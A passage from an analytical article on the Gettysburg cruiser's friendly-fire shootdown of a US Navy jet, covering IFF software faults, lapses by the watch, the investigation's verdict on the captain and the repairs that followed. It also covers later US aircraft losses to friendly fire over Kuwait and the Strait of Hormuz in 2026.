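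| An electronic-warfare operator on the Gettysburg | The jet's radar emissions identified it | He apparently reported by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message stuck in the computer | Station HYPO |
| A woman on the carrier | The jet was friendly | She said so on the air-defence circuit but did not persist | Station HYPO |
| The strike group's lawyer | Friendly symbols had appeared on a supposed missile | Word spread, but nobody gave an order | Marine Corps Times |
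| Somebody on a voice circuit | The ship was firing at friends | The call was "Stop shooting at us" | Marine Corps Times |

If the first row is accurate, the ship's earliest evidence about this jet was correct, but the ship lost it. When radar coverage returned, the jet looked to the crew like a new contact with no history. In the usual account of misidentification, a crew holds on to a wrong first impression, but this crew would have done better to keep theirs.

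The operator in the second row may have had the best evidence on the ship, because it did not depend on the IFF system. Eyer says the Navy's engineers had known since 2021 that such reports could get stuck. He thinks the operator might have averted disaster by speaking to the captain directly. This is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere that the software faults made the engagement "inevitable".

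The watch lacked what the Navy calls "forceful backup", speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague or superior from making a mistake. Investigators wrote that the sailors had trained in it and held certificates, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also thought that "physiological and psychological factors" might have weakened the watch's grasp of events, and Business Insider mentions fatigue.

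Eyer trusts the certificates much less. He claims that the Gettysburg's performance in training would once have counted as failure, and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers. If he is right, the crew's training record is a poor guide to what anyone could expect of them in combat, and more of the responsibility belongs to those who sent the ship.

### Five minutes without an order

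The lawyer noticed the friendly symbols at 23:25, the minute of the first launch, and the call to stop shooting followed. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for this situation. Yet for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer who watches the battle for the admiral, did not order a hold fire, a cease fire or a break in any engagement.

Only action in the first of those minutes could have made much difference to the second jet, because the cruiser fired at it about a minute after firing at the first. That left very little time for anyone to turn a lawyer's observation into an order and send it on the right circuit. The investigators still thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. For the remaining minutes, the cruiser had no order from the carrier not to fire at anything else it was tracking, including the third aircraft.

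The strike group used what the Navy calls command by negation. A subordinate commander, such as the captain responsible for air defence, goes ahead unless the admiral or his watch officer overrules him. This saves time under attack, but if they say nothing because they are confused, he still goes ahead. Patriot's automatic mode worked the same way, with the computer firing unless its operators stopped it.

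TWZ reports that calls for the cruiser to stop were "ignored or unheard", so it is uncertain what happened aboard. If sailors heard the calls but dismissed them because they were sure the target was a missile, that would be good evidence that the label had biased them. If they never heard the calls, that would show only that the circuits were overloaded or that people were listening to the wrong ones. The carrier and cruiser were also giving the aircrews conflicting information, so the confusion was not limited to the cruiser.

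### The verdict on Captain Hodges

The investigators mainly blamed the captain. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense, The Aviationist, Task & Purpose and The Washington Times. TWZ quotes the phrase as "neither responsible nor prudent". This is almost certainly a mistake, since the other four outlets agree and TWZ's quotation contains another apparent slip, "CDEC" for CEC, the abbreviation for the radar-sharing system.

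The investigators judged the decision against "the totality of information available" to the captain. This is a demanding test, because a report stuck in the computer was in some sense available to the ship but had not reached him. The investigators also acknowledged that he had low awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

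Their case against the captain is stronger if it concerns the preceding weeks. The full sentence in TWZ's version adds that he was able to understand and address the poor condition of the equipment and the weak skills of the watch. A captain who knew that his IFF was unreliable could have told every new watch to treat a missing reply as no evidence. He could also have insisted on a count of the jets still in the air, particularly since he had objected to the change in their task. On this reading, his error at 23:25 resulted largely from not asking the right questions beforehand.

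U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), named three contributing causes: too little training together, too little forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. It did not mention the equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also describes malfunctions in the IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. Navy officials who briefed reporters on the same day talked at length about faulty software, so the summary overstates the role of human factors.

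Vice Admiral George Wikoff accepted a share of the blame when he signed off on the investigation. He wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and skills. Senior officers also criticised the Gettysburg's captain, whereas those who responded to the Vincennes shootdown had defended its captain's decision to fire and put the principal responsibility on Iran.

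Whether the Navy dismissed Hodges is less clear than some headlines suggest. He left the ship in January 2025, and both TWZ and Marine Corps Times write that the Navy "relieved" him, a word that in naval usage covers an ordinary handover as well as a dismissal. The Washington Times says that he had finished a standard two-year tour. Eyer also writes that the Navy did not fire Hodges, though Eyer thought the captain's career was over. Officials said only that they had taken "accountability actions" across all the operators involved. Investigators found that an account of the ejection had earlier reached social media because the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repetition.

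### Fifty-five million dollars of repairs

A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault was "across the board", not just on cruisers. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, so other crews had presumably been trusting blank IFF results caused by the same fault. The Gettysburg had the fault even though it was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation that included its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

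Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The official said the software work was still under way.

Better software should make friendly jets less likely to appear as "unknown". It would not help when a crew think all the jets have landed, or when a sailor knows a jet is friendly but says so only once. Eyer writes that Navy engineers deliver Aegis software with known faults and do not tell the ships what they are. Some faults are unavoidable in a program of this size, and most are trivial. But his complaint suggests that telling crews about the faults would be a cheaper remedy, since they can allow for an unreliable IFF only if they know it is unreliable.

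### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The United States lost three more aircraft, all F-15E fighter-bombers, to friendly fire over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during its war with Iran. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 reportedly shot them down. Sources who spoke to CBS News for *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also attributed the losses to Kuwaiti forces. About a month later, one of the American pilots was shot down again, this time by a surface-to-air missile over Iran.

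No investigation appears to have published findings on how the three jets were mistaken for hostile aircraft. If a Kuwaiti fighter fired, its pilot might have identified them himself or relied on an identification from ground controllers. One wrong identification might have been applied to the whole formation, or each jet might have been misidentified separately. Until somebody publishes the sequence of events, the case can't be used as evidence for or against the influence of a first identification.

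Even less is known about the US Air Force F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and is in good condition. Early reports suggested that Iran was not responsible. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz*, an official said that intelligence agencies had seen no flashes on the ground, and intercepted messages reportedly showed Iranian officials asking who had done it. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the Iranian armed forces said another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, though an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account.

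On 6 December US Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". The Pentagon announced the same day that it would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted by another U.S. aircraft* (2026). The phrase therefore does not specify an error such as selecting the wrong track.

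Central Command said that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on merchant ships and American forces. The Gettysburg had fired in similar circumstances. But the command has not said what the other aircraft's crew thought they were targeting, or who had identified it for them. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly. The full investigation had just begun.
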